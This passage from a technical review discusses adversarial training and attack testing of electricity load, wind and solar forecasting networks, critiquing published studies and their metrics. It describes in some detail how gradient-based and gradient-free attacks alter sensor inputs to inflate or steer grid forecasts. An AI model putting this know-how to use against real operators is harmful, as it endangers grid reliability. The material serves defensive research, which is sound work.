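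The developer can also start with a radius of zero and raise it over the first part of training. A strong attack on a network that has not yet learned anything about load may teach it to ignore its inputs, and the gradual start lets it learn the daily and weekly patterns first. Because this schedule leaves fewer updates at the full radius, training should continue for a while after reaching it, and the developer should choose the final model by its error under attack at that radius.

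The objective so far measures error against the true outcome. Instead, one can penalize the deviation from the clean forecast, with the loss

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of (f(x + δ) − f(x))².

For a linear model this comes to r² + βP², without the cross term 2|r|P. The truth-based loss therefore penalizes sensitivity to perturbations most on days that the model already forecasts badly, while the deviation-based loss penalizes it equally on all days. The deviation-based loss matches a stability guarantee, and the truth-based loss matches an accuracy guarantee. The search for the largest deviation works even on windows whose outcome isn't known yet, but it needs a random start because the deviation and its gradient are both zero at the clean window.

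A grid operator may worry more about forecasts that are too low than about ones that are too high. But if the attack searches only for the input that lowers the forecast most, the model can reduce its training loss by forecasting high all the time. If the attacker can move a forecast by 80 MW, adding 80 MW to every forecast makes the worst low forecast exactly right, but the operator then pays for 80 MW of unnecessary generation on every normal day. Using squared error against the true value as the attack's objective avoids this if the model's clean forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because the search then pushes some forecasts up and others down. Running a search in each direction and keeping the worse result is safer, but takes about 2K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. To make shortages count for more, the developer can give low forecasts a higher weight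 in the loss and still search both ways.

### Training against a learned attacker

When a model forecasts many related series together, an attacker may change the forecast for one series by tampering with others. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that leave the target series alone and alter a limited number of the rest. One of these attacks chooses which series to alter by running PGD on all the series, then keeping the changes only in those that changed most in total.

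Training replaces the search with a second model, the attacker. For each series, the attacker produces the mean and spread of a random perturbation and the probability of applying it. These probabilities are set so that the expected number of altered series stays within a limit. Training alternates between updating the attacker's parameters to increase the expected squared error and updating the forecaster's weights to make the true outcomes more likely under its forecasts, holding the other model fixed each time. The defender doesn't know which series an attacker will target or how many it can alter, so during training any series may change and the limit is five.

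Most of the tests use DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution for ten series at once. The data are hourly electricity use by customers, road traffic in San Francisco, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views. The attacker uses the PGD-based attack and may alter every series except the targets. Each altered reading can change by up to half of the largest value in the window, far more than in the previous section. The DeepVAR rows below give the weighted quantile loss, which scores the forecast distribution at nine levels from 10% to 90%. The rows for Informer, a transformer that makes single-valued forecasts, give mean squared error. Lower is better for both.

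| Data and model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, learned attacker | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, noise training | Attacked, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, DeepVAR | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.750 |
| Traffic, DeepVAR | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| Taxi, DeepVAR | 1.214 | 1.045 | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia, DeepVAR | 0.165 | 0.233 | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.219 |
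| Traffic, Informer, 24 hours | 0.055 | 0.064 | 1.314 | 0.829 | 2.182 |
| Traffic, Informer, 168 hours | 0.359 | 0.394 | 1.214 | 1.294 | 1.178 |

Training against the learned attacker helps DeepVAR a great deal on traffic and Wikipedia data. On electricity data, it lowers the quantile loss under attack from 0.83 ± 0.40 to 0.75 ± 0.43, a small gain relative to the spread. But the average percentage error of the mean forecast under the same attack rises from 101% to 125%, possibly because the training rewards a wider forecast distribution, which improves the quantile loss without stopping the attack from shifting the distribution's centre. Under a learned attack on three series, the defended electricity model also had a higher quantile loss than the undefended one (0.81 against 0.72).

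On the 24-hour Informer forecasts, the defence made the results much worse, and training on random noise was clearly better. Liu and colleagues report this in an appendix without explaining it. One possible explanation is that alternating training does not converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when the attacker and model take turns giving their best response, the process may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists in their setting.

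The improvement in clean accuracy in three of the four DeepVAR rows is also odd, because the linear theory predicts a loss. Perhaps the ordinary models overfitted and any disturbance in training would have helped, since noise training also improved clean accuracy on electricity and traffic. The electricity, taxi and Wikipedia scores each cover one series at one time step, so I put little weight on small differences. The results do support testing this defence on one's own model before using it.

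### Training on random noise or fixed patterns

Adding random noise to the inputs takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no search. For a linear model, independent noise with variance σᵢ² on each input raises the expected squared error to r² + Σ σᵢ²wᵢ². The added term also penalizes the weights, but only weakly. If the noise is uniform within the caps, σᵢ² is εᵢ²/3, and with 168 equally weighted inputs the noise penalty is about 1/500 of the adversarial P² term. A developer can raise the noise level to compensate, but noise large enough to match the worst case would obscure the individual readings.

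Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a forecaster on data altered by three fixed patterns of tampering. One pattern multiplies a stretch of readings by a constant, another ramps readings up and back down, and the last multiplies randomly chosen readings. The forecaster is a small network that takes a week of hourly loads and predicts the next day's average load. They trained it on two years of data from one zone of a public forecasting competition and tested it on a third year. They generated the altered windows once, before training, and did not search for damaging inputs, though they call the method adversarial training.

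Some changes to the input move a load forecast far more than others of the same size, and a worst-case search is designed to find them. Their reason for seeing little need for optimization was that any change to the input changes the forecast, which is true but doesn't account for these differences in effect. The network can also partly cancel a fixed pattern of changes. Tang and colleagues feed it the logarithms of the loads, so doubling a reading always adds 0.69 to the input, and a constant elsewhere in the network can offset that without reducing the network's reliance on the reading.

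To limit the loss of clean accuracy, they rejected every setting that raised the clean MAPE above 10%, compared with 7.6% under ordinary training. Doubling 2 of the 168 readings in training gave a clean MAPE of 9.8%, while doubling 10 gave 24.6%. The versions they chose for the three patterns all had a clean MAPE between 9.7% and 9.8%.

All three beat the ordinary network when the tampering was strong, even when it followed a pattern they hadn't trained on, and did slightly worse when it was weak or absent. Every test used one of the same three patterns, so the results don't show how the models would perform against an attacker who follows the model's gradients. The procedure also picks its settings by their error on the test year, which makes the reported errors somewhat optimistic.

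### How training goes wrong, and how it shows

A forecaster that has overfitted to one attack has a low error under the search used in training but a much higher error when the attack uses more steps, new random starts or a different pattern. This difference doesn't show up in the training loss. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that error under attack is often much higher on new data than on the training data. Developers should therefore track error under attack on held-out windows throughout training, using a stronger search than the one they train on.

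Flattened peaks are the forecasting version of a failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in small image networks. These networks classified accurately after ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A forecaster that fails this way drifts towards the average load, so its forecasts are too low on hot afternoons and too high at night. Average error can hide the problem, because a forecast that is 250 MW too low in the highest 1% of hours adds only 2.5 MW to the yearly MAE. The signed error at peaks and troughs reveals it, as does comparing the forecast's daily range with the actual one. A larger network may help, because Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell as they added capacity. Otherwise, the remedy is a smaller radius or more clean data in training.

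In the simplest recurrent networks, the influence of a reading shrinks or grows by some factor every hour. Over 168 hours, a factor of 0.95 leaves about 0.02% of it, and a factor of 1.05 multiplies it by about 3,600. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves an old reading by a full step even when the gradient is too small to give a reliable direction. Large gradients disrupt the weight updates, because a single damaging window can produce a gradient thousands of times the usual size and undo earlier progress. The LSTM's gates reduce both effects but don't remove them. These problems typically show up as sudden jumps in the training loss and very different results from runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Capping the size of the gradient before each update usually helps, and a lower learning rate or a slower increase in the radius may help too.

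## Testing a trained forecaster against attacks

A forecaster can overfit to the attack it was trained on, so the final test needs later data and attacks not used in training. It should also run on the complete system that issues the forecasts.

### Holding out later seasons

Two 168-hour windows that start an hour apart share 167 readings. If a tester draws test windows at random from the whole record, nearly every one has a close copy in the training data, and the measured error is too low on both clean and attacked inputs. The test period should therefore follow the training period, with a gap long enough that no reading appears in both. It should also last a full year, since a test on winter data alone can't measure how well the model forecasts demand from air conditioning. The constants for scaling the inputs must come from the training period alone.

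In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) train on the oldest 60% of each dataset, choose settings on the next 20% and test on the last 20%. Their wind turbine record covers just under three years, so its test data run from about January to July and include no autumn.

### Attacking harder than in training

If training used seven gradient steps from one start, the test could begin with 20 steps from each of several starts: the clean window and ten random points. The tester keeps the most damaging input found for each window, then repeatedly doubles the number of steps until doubling raises the average error under attack by less than, say, 1%.

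Doubling checks only one version of the search, and a search with a badly chosen step size can level off early. On public forecasting datasets, Anand and Pappas found that gradient-free attacks caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. The test is therefore worth repeating with several step sizes.

The search also needs a reference value to push the forecast away from. A tester working on past data can use the true outcome, but a real attacker would not know it, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's forecast from clean inputs instead. This measures how far the forecast can move, but it can understate the error. For example, if a forecast is 100 MW too high and the attack lowers it by 80 MW, the error shrinks to 20 MW.

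Several kinds of attack need no gradients:

- Random noise. Heinrich and colleagues draw 100 noise patterns per window and keep the worst.
- Estimated slopes. The attacker changes one input slightly, reruns the forecast and notes the difference. For a week of hourly readings, each step takes about 168 extra forecasts.
- Random directions. The attacker tries a step forwards and a step back along a randomly chosen direction, and keeps whichever does more damage. Zhang and colleagues use single readings as directions, and also smooth waves across the window.
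- Transfer. The tester finds damaging inputs for another model, such as an undefended network trained on the same data, and feeds them to the defended one.

The attacked error to report is the one that takes, for each window, the worst input from any of these attacks.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticizes existing attacks on forecasters for altering each window independently. Successive windows share most of their readings, so an independent attack may raise a reading by 40 MW in one window and lower the same reading by 40 MW in the next. This can't happen if the operator stores each reading once. Independent attacks are still suitable for testing the worst case of a single forecast, but they overstate the damage over a day. To estimate the damage over a day, the tester should search for one altered series and add up the errors of all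 the forecasts that use it.

### Attacking the deployed system

Operators rarely run a forecasting network alone. Their software also fills gaps, clips implausible values and may average several models, so the attack should target the final forecast and take all of this processing into account. If the system averages five networks, the tester should use the gradient of the average. If it adds random noise to the inputs, one gradient reflects only one draw of the noise, so the tester should average the gradients from perhaps 50 draws at each step of the attack, then measure the damage on new draws.

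If the system includes an alarm for suspicious data, a realistic attack has to avoid setting it off. Anand and Pappas model this by limiting their attacker with an anomaly detector instead of a cap on the size of the changes. Their search stops at the first step that would trigger the alarm. A better search would step back and continue in a direction that doesn't trigger it, so their results may understate what a careful attacker could do.

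### When the gradient search fails

A defence can make the gradients that PGD relies on useless without removing the damaging inputs. The linear forecaster from the first section adds 60 MW for every degree above 20 °C. Suppose a developer rounds its temperature input to the nearest degree to absorb small changes. At 22.3 °C the model receives 22, and the slope with respect to temperature is zero, as it was at 19.8 °C in the air-conditioning example, so PGD finds no harmful change to the temperature. Testing with random noise would sometimes reveal the risk, because a half-degree rise to 22.8 °C rounds to 23 and adds 60 MW to the forecast, twice what it would add without rounding.

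*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which defences obstruct gradients. Some make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, as rounding does, some randomize it, and some pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. An LSTM reading a week of data may have exploding or vanishing gradients even without a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, relied on obstructed gradients.

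The clearest sign of obstructed gradients is that a gradient-free attack, or even random noise, does more damage than PGD, which has more information and should be the stronger attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that obstructed gradients don't affect attacks that never use them, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as strong evidence of the problem when such attacks succeed and gradient attacks fail. Another warning sign is a large jump in error when the tester switches to a stronger attack.

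Testers should also repeat the attack at two, four and eight times the intended radius. With a large enough radius, an attacker can replace the inputs for a January night with those for a July afternoon, so the error must become large unless the model ignores its inputs. If the measured error stays flat, the attack's search for damaging inputs has probably failed.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers treat five common signs of gradient obfuscation as a conclusive test, although some cases of it show none of them. Their main concern is defences that add random noise.

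### Measuring the damage

Let x* be the worst input found for a window. Three measures cover most purposes:

- Attacked error: the average of L(f(x*), y), in the same units as the clean error.
- Error ratio: attacked error divided by clean error.
- Deviation: the average of |f(x*) − f(x)|, the distance from the clean forecast.

The deviation needs its own search, because the input that moves the forecast furthest may not be the one that causes the largest error.

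Dividing a model's error under attack by its error on clean data makes inaccurate models look more robust than they are. Suppose network A has an MAE of 100 MW on clean data and 300 MW under attack, while network B has 400 and 600 MW. A's ratio is 3 and B's is 1.5, so B looks twice as robust, though its error is higher in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a very accurate model can have an alarmingly high ratio and still forecast acceptably under attack, so they also plot absolute error against perturbation size.

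Every test should include a persistence forecast, which repeats the last reading or yesterday's load in the same hour. Its worst-case error can be calculated without searching for an attack. If each load reading can be wrong by up to 50 MW, the attacked MAE is exactly the clean MAE plus 50 MW. With a clean MAE of 350 MW, persistence would have an attacked MAE of 400 MW. It would be more accurate than network B and less accurate than network A, both on clean data and under attack. A defended network with an attacked MAE above 400 MW would be less accurate under attack than persistence.

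Averaging the error over a year dilutes the damage from attacks on a few hours, just as it hides flattened peaks. Results should therefore also include the signed error by hour of day, by season and for the highest-load hours.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure error only on the attacked time steps, so the unattacked steps don't dilute it. On household power data, they report that choosing those steps selectively raised the error by a factor of up to 2.42, with fewer than 10% of steps attacked. Their rule picks the steps where the model's prediction interval is widest. They describe the model as most confident at these steps, but a wide interval normally means low confidence, and errors there are probably larger even without an attack. A fair test would therefore compare the error under attack with the clean error on the same steps.

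### Scores for attacks that aim at a chosen forecast

Some attackers want a particular wrong forecast, such as steadily rising wind power, perhaps to profit from the market's reaction. Heinrich and colleagues score a model's resistance to this from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). Their performance robustness score (PRS) measures the loss of accuracy:

PRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(attacked forecast, truth) / RMSE(clean forecast, truth)), 1 ).

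If the attack doubles the error, PRS = exp(1 − 2) = 0.37. If the error stays the same or falls, PRS is 1.

The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures how much closer the forecast has moved to the attacker's target:

DRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(clean forecast, target) / RMSE(attacked forecast, target)), 1 ).

Halving the distance to the target again gives 0.37. (Both formulas add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) An attacker may instead want the forecast anywhere within a range, such as 50% to 75% of capacity. The distances then count only how far each hour's forecast falls outside that range.

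A model needs both scores to be high, because an attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) combines them:

TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS),

where β sets how many times as important DRS is as PRS. With β = 1, a PRS of 0.9 and a DRS of 0.1 give a TARS of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.5.

PRS depends on the ratio between the errors with and without an attack, so it doesn't show how many megawatts of error the attack adds. A window whose error rises from 10 to 50 MW scores 0.02, while one whose error rises from 400 to 800 MW scores 0.37, although the extra error is ten times larger. Heinrich and colleagues compute the score for each window and then average the scores, so the mean PRS can't be calculated from average errors. Their wind farm LSTM had a mean PRS of 0.79, while its average errors would have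 given 0.83. The scores are useful for comparing different targets on one model, but an operator also needs the errors in megawatts.

### Testing with sensor faults

Two benchmarks from 2026 replace the attacker with simulated equipment faults. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity use, transformer-station readings and weather. They used four kinds of fault at five levels of severity:

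- a brief disturbance with distorted timing;
- related variables falling out of step;
- a change in the series' level, trend or rhythm while blocks of readings go missing;
- a sensor error that spreads to related readings.

The table gives mean squared errors. The last column averages each dataset's error ratio, so it doesn't equal one column divided by the other.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Error ratio |
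|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three pretrained models were highly accurate on clean data and degraded most under faults. The claim about accuracy fits only TimesFM well, which had the second-lowest clean error, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The three models' average error did rise most under faults, both in absolute terms and as a ratio. By median degradation, however, they rank 18th, 17th and 10th for robustness, and iTransformer ranks last.

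The failures were large mainly because of how the faults work. Disturbed timing and broken links between variables raised no model's median error by more than 18%, and the other two faults caused almost all the damage. Every forecast was scored against the undisturbed future, so a model that follows its latest readings is wrong when the input shows a lasting change in load. Even repeating the last value gave a root mean square error of about 11 standard deviations, if the data are scaled as the clean errors suggest. A simple range check would catch many such readings. Zhao and colleagues credit the LSTM's resilience to smoothing in its hidden state. The LSTM's gates also limit how large that state can become, which may matter more with inputs this extreme.

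Windmann and colleagues inject eight milder faults one at a time, including constant offsets, noise, spikes, timing errors, frozen sensors and missing data. They report error on clean data, error under the worst fault and the ratio of the two. On the transformer-station dataset ETTh1, which both benchmarks use, the newer Chronos-2 had a worst-fault ratio of 1.45, compared with 371 for Chronos in *TS-Fault*. The models and input windows differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in faults.

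Their wind turbine results show why the persistence forecast matters. Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio, 1.16, but on clean data it was less accurate than repeating the last value. The GRU had the lowest ratio, 1.06, and the lowest error under its worst fault, though two other networks were slightly more accurate on clean data.

A forecaster that fails on a fault within the perturbation set is not robust to deliberate attack, because an attacker could cause the same fault. Passing a fault test is only weak evidence of robustness, because faults aren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, and Windmann and colleagues deliberately leave attacks built against a particular model out of their tests. The German wind network, for example, withstood random noise but not PGD.

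Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to faults. In tests by Windmann and colleagues, PGD training lowered the average worst-fault ratio by 0.06 on wind turbine data, where noise and other wrong values caused most of the harm. It raised the ratio by 0.02 on road traffic data, where frozen sensors and missing readings caused most of the harm, though that change is too small to be sure of. A sensor that freezes at 6,500 MW while load climbs to 8,500 MW is off by 2,000 MW, far outside a perturbation set of ±40 MW. Windmann and colleagues recommend testing a forecaster on faults recorded in the system where it will run.

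## What adversarial training has gained and cost in load, wind and solar studies

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how much the clean error rises, how much the attacked error falls, and how often attacks happen.

Four groups have reported energy models' errors on clean data with and without adversarial training. Heinrich and colleagues used adversarial training on two kinds of wind forecaster, an LSTM for single Australian wind farms and a CNN for all of Germany. Xu and Teng trained a load forecaster to withstand the loss of its weather inputs. In *FEMUS-Nowcast*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated solar panel output from photographs of the sky. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) predicted one household's daily electricity use.

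In the table, a "defended" model is one that has had adversarial training, and the clean cost is the relative change in clean error.

| Model and error measure | Allowed change | Clean, ordinary | Clean, defended | Clean cost | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wind CNN, RMSE in % of capacity | About 0.5 m/s per wind speed | 5.24 | 6.22 | +19% | 46.18 | 7.77 |
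| Wind-farm LSTM, RMSE in % of capacity | About 0.5 m/s per wind speed | 12.90 | 13.24 | +3% | 15.30 | 14.99 |
| City load network, MAPE in % | Weather inputs withheld, zeros filled in | 6.07 | 6.95 | +14% | – | – |
| City load network, MAPE in % | Weather inputs withheld, averages filled in | 6.07 | 6.88 | +13% | – | – |
| Solar CNN, sunny days, RMSE in kW | 2% of the brightness range per pixel | 0.411 | 0.389 | −5% | 3.278 | 0.434 |
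| Solar CNN, cloudy days, RMSE in kW | 2% of the brightness range per pixel | 3.044 | 3.047 | +0.1% | 7.623 | 2.863 |
| Household LSTM, one-step attack, RMSE on a 0–1 scale | 25% of the range per reading | 0.0764 | 0.0761 | −0.4% | 0.375 | 0.093 |
| Household LSTM, repeated-step attack, RMSE on a 0–1 scale | 25% of the range per reading | 0.0764 | 0.0802 | +5% | 0.458 | 0.107 |

The load rows have empty cells because Xu and Teng measured how far an attack moved the forecast, not the forecast's error. The solar and household rows look best, but they come from the weakest tests.

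### A large gain for Germany and almost none for single wind farms

For the German CNN, adversarial training looks like a good bargain. Clean RMSE rose by 0.98 percentage points of capacity, while RMSE under attack fell by 38.4 points. Germany had 63.9 GW of wind capacity in 2021, so on that scale the cost is about 600 MW of extra error and the gain is more than 24 GW. (The CNN forecasts only onshore wind, so the real amounts are somewhat smaller.)

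The wind-farm LSTM gained far less. Adversarial training raised its RMSE on clean data by 0.34 points, slightly more than the 0.31-point reduction under attack.

Figures like these give a break-even rate of attack. If an attacker tampers with a share p of all forecasts, the mean squared error is

(1 − p) · (clean RMSE)² + p · (attacked RMSE)².

The defended and undefended models are equally accurate overall when

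p = C / (C + G),

where C is the rise in squared clean error and G is the fall in squared attacked error. For the CNN, C = 6.22² − 5.24² ≈ 11 and G = 46.18² − 7.77² ≈ 2,072, so p is about 0.5%, or 47 hours a year. For the LSTM, C ≈ 8.9 and G ≈ 9.4, so p is about 49%. These values are rough, because the published errors are averages over several farms or test periods. Still, an operator would have to expect tampering in nearly every second forecast before hardening the LSTM made sense.

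The CNN's attacked error of 7.77% is probably too low, because another attack tested by Heinrich and colleagues raised the error more. Under the plain attack, which only tries to maximize error, the defended CNN had a performance robustness score of 0.82, where 1 means no added error. It scored 0.61 under an attack that pushed forecasts towards the top quarter of capacity. Those scores correspond to errors of about 1.2 and 1.5 times the unattacked error.

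Both attacks had the same limits, so the one designed only to cause a large error should have done at least as much damage as the one that also had to hit a target. The untargeted search must have missed inputs that cause larger errors.

A likely reason is that the search starts from the clean forecast and pushes each hour further in the direction of its existing error. When a forecast is already too low, the search pushes it down and soon reaches zero, although a wind forecast can be wrong by much more in the upward direction. If a ratio of 1.5 held for every window, the defended CNN's attacked RMSE would be about 9%, still far below 46%. Searching in both directions, as suggested earlier for training, would probably have found much of the difference.

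The defence carried over to attacks that the CNN was not trained on. Heinrich and colleagues trained it only against the plain attack, but its combined robustness score (TARS) against attacks that steer forecasts towards four chosen shapes rose from 0.01 or less to between 0.69 and 0.79. Some individual forecasts remained easy to steer.

### Why the two wind models differ

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The CNN takes 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it forecasts, while the LSTM takes only eight for its whole eight-hour forecast. Many small changes can add up in the CNN, as in the linear example, and a study of image classifiers also suggests this. But Heinrich and colleagues didn't test the idea on their own models. One could test it directly by averaging the weather maps onto coarser grids, retraining the CNN on each and checking whether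 its error under attack falls.

Other differences between the two models could matter just as much:

- The attacker leaves the LSTM's past power readings alone, so the model always has some true information about current output. If this protects it, the damage should be smallest in the first forecast hours and grow later.
- The attacker can raise the wind speed at one grid point and lower it at the next. A limit on differences between neighbouring points would rule out many such maps, and the CNN might look much less fragile under it.
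- The CNNs had less data. Heinrich and colleagues cut two and a half years of German records into eight blocks and trained a separate network on part of each, so no CNN saw even four months. Each LSTM had 16.5 months.

None of these explanations has been tested either, but the physical one has the most support. For wind speed changes like those in the attack, the power curve allows output to change by up to 10% of rated power. The LSTM's RMSE rose by 2.4 points under attack, well within that limit, while the CNN's rose by 41 points.

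In the example Heinrich and colleagues show, they had to alter the LSTM's input wind speeds by up to three standard deviations (about 10 m/s) before its forecast matched the attacker's target. The altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the resulting power forecast, so the LSTM seems to have responded roughly as a good model should if the wind really were different. Adversarial training therefore had little unwarranted sensitivity to remove and could bring little gain.

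They also suggest replacing the weather-map model with robust forecasts for several individual wind farms, scaled up to the region. That might keep the LSTM's resistance to attack, but they did not check whether it would match the CNN's clean accuracy. The undefended CNN's clean RMSE of 5.24% of capacity is for all of Germany, so the comparison would have to use regional totals, where the errors of individual farms partly cancel.

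### Load forecasts with missing weather data

Xu and Teng's forecaster is a small ReLU network with layers of 40, 20 and 10 units. It predicts a city's hourly load from weather and calendar data, without using past load. The attacker withholds weather inputs, and the operator fills the gaps with zeros or averages.

Squared error grows in both directions from the true load. The worst inputs to withhold are therefore always the ones that give either the highest possible forecast or the lowest. Xu and Teng find both for every training hour with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an optimization method that can give exact answers for small ReLU networks. They then train on the sum

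L = L_clean + β_max · L_max + β_min · L_min,

where L_max and L_min are the squared errors at the highest and lowest forecasts, and both weights are 1.

The search took about half an hour per pass through the 32,000 hours of data, or 1.7 minutes with parallel computing. MILP seems unnecessary for six inputs, because trying all 64 combinations for every hour takes only about two million evaluations of a very small network. It would become useful with many more inputs.

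Xu and Teng put the increase in error on clean data at 1%, measured in percentage points of MAPE. On test data, MAPE rose from 6.07% to 6.95% for the model trained with zeros and to 6.88% for the one trained with averages. These are increases of 0.88 and 0.81 points, or 14% and 13% of the original error. Reading the 1% as a relative increase would therefore understate the increase by a factor of more than ten.

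In return, adversarial training generally cut the shift in forecasts that an attack could cause by more than half. This makes the forecasts more stable, but not necessarily more accurate under attack. A model that used only calendar data would be perfectly stable, so its clean MAPE would be a useful benchmark. If it were 7%, the defended model would have gained almost nothing by using weather data, whereas 12% would make the defence look good.

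Xu and Teng assigned hours to training and test data at random and kept the weights that did best on the test data. Both choices make all the clean errors look too low. They could also overstate or understate how much adversarial training increases clean error. A test on a later year would settle this.

When withheld inputs were replaced with zeros, withholding them to lower the forecast worked much better than withholding them to raise it. Training with equal weights therefore concentrates on the low forecasts, and Xu and Teng propose correcting this by raising β_max and lowering β_min. Equal weights may still be better for an operator who mainly fears shortages.

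Defending against missing inputs may not require adversarial training, because a missing temperature is obvious, while a falsified one looks like any other. The operator could keep the ordinary model for days with complete data and switch to another when something is missing. The clean error would then stay at 6.07%. With six inputs, 64 small networks, including the calendar-only one, would cover every combination of available and missing inputs. Better substitute values would also help, since replacing a missing temperature with zero on Xu and Teng's scale sets it to the lowest temperature in the data.

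### Two studies that found little or no clean cost

Tusher and colleagues claim that their defended solar model has no trade-off in any scenario. The model estimates the solar panels' current output from a single colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, so it isn't strictly a forecasting model. To train the defended version, they altered 20% of the training images with a mixture of one-step attacks and PGD and left the rest clean.

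The claim nearly holds on clean images. RMSE fell from 0.411 to 0.389 kW on sunny days and stayed almost the same on cloudy days, while sunny-day MAE rose by 2%. This is plausible because a network trained mostly on clean images should lose little accuracy on them.

The evidence that the defended model is robust has a problem. On cloudy days, its RMSE was lower under attack (2.863 kW) than on clean images (3.047 kW), and the same was true of all seven attack settings in the main comparison. Tusher and colleagues interpret this as a surprising benefit of adversarial training. But an attacker can always leave the image unaltered, so a competent search for the largest error would find one at least as large as the error on the clean image. They probably computed the altered images for the undefended network and then tested the defended one on them. Attacks are often much less effective against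 a model other than the one they were computed for.

The PGD attack also looks faulty. It did less damage to the undefended model than a single-step attack with the same limit on pixel changes. Tusher and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the allowed changes and cite an earlier study that found the same. A simpler explanation, judging by their image-quality figures, is that PGD used less of its allowance. It typically changed each pixel by about 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the single-step attack, out of a permitted 0.02.

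The defended model did less well in a stronger test in the same paper, where an iterative attack raised its sunny-day RMSE by 40%, from 0.389 to 0.543 kW. As printed, this attack is the same procedure as the paper's PGD. The 40% figure understates the damage, because only 30% of the test images were attacked and the RMSE was averaged over all of them. If the attacked images were typical and made up the same share in this test, the RMSE on those images was about 0.79 kW, twice the clean value. By the same calculation, the undefended model's RMSE under the one-step attack was about 6 kW, so the defence probably still helped a great deal.

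The paper's description of its training data is also inconsistent. According to the text, the training images were altered, but the printed algorithm builds the adversarial training set from the test images. If the algorithm were right, the clean comparison would be worthless. It's more likely a notation mistake, because a network trained on the test images should have had a much lower clean error than the undefended one.

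Krishan and colleagues' household study has similar problems. They averaged four years of readings into about 1,400 daily values and trained an LSTM to predict each day from the day before. They then altered the data with a one-step or iterative attack, added the altered copies to the training set and trained a new model. By their account, they computed all the altered data from the original model. They may therefore never have trained or tested the new model on attacks that use its own gradients, and such attacks could produce higher errors than those in the table.

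Any loss of accuracy on clean data in this study is too small to distinguish from chance. The two defended models had clean RMSEs of 0.0761 and 0.0802, against 0.0764 for the undefended model. But Krishan and colleagues had picked that undefended model because it scored best of several on the test data. Three other undefended versions, which differed only in how they used validation data, scored between 0.0805 and 0.0807. Compared with those, both defended models look slightly better. The test data cover only about 140 days, which makes small differences even harder to trust.

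They also tried a second defence, which disturbs the gradients used to update the network's weights and leaves the inputs unchanged. It gave test errors of 0.097 to 0.101, roughly 30% above the undefended model's clean error, and protected the model less well than adding altered data did. This method differs from adversarial training, but the result shows that disturbing the training process can greatly reduce accuracy without providing much protection.

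*Research on adversarial attack and defense of photovoltaic power prediction* (Zhou, 2025) describes a simpler test on past solar output data. It adapts the one-step attack to an LSTM by replacing the classifier's loss with squared error, and reports that adversarial training made the model more robust. One-step attacks can be much weaker than PGD, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence of protection.

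### Transformers and large pretrained models

The road-traffic tests described earlier give the clearest figures for how much adversarial training raises a transformer's error on clean data. Training against Liu and colleagues' learned attacker raised Informer's clean error by 16% at 24 hours and 10% at 168 hours. That defence differs from ordinary PGD training, so the figures may not apply to load forecasting.

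Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing regional heat load forecasting through sophisticated data-driven methodologies*, combined adversarial training with attention in a model of heat demand in Danish homes. They report a mean absolute error 13% to 17% below that of competing methods, and better stability under attack. The lower clean error can't be attributed to adversarial training, because the model also has a new component for daily and longer cycles that could account for the whole improvement. Measuring how adversarial training affects clean error would require comparing the same model with and without it.

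For large pretrained models, the main results so far concern vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them on eight datasets from several fields, including energy and weather. Besides simply increasing the error, they tried to steer each forecast ŷ towards a target of the form

target for hour t = a · ŷₜ + c(t).

With a = −1 and c = 0, the target is the negative of the forecast. With a = 1 and c(t) = 20t MW, the target rises above the forecast by another 20 MW each hour, from 20 MW in the first hour to 480 MW in the 24th. An operator might well miss this drift.

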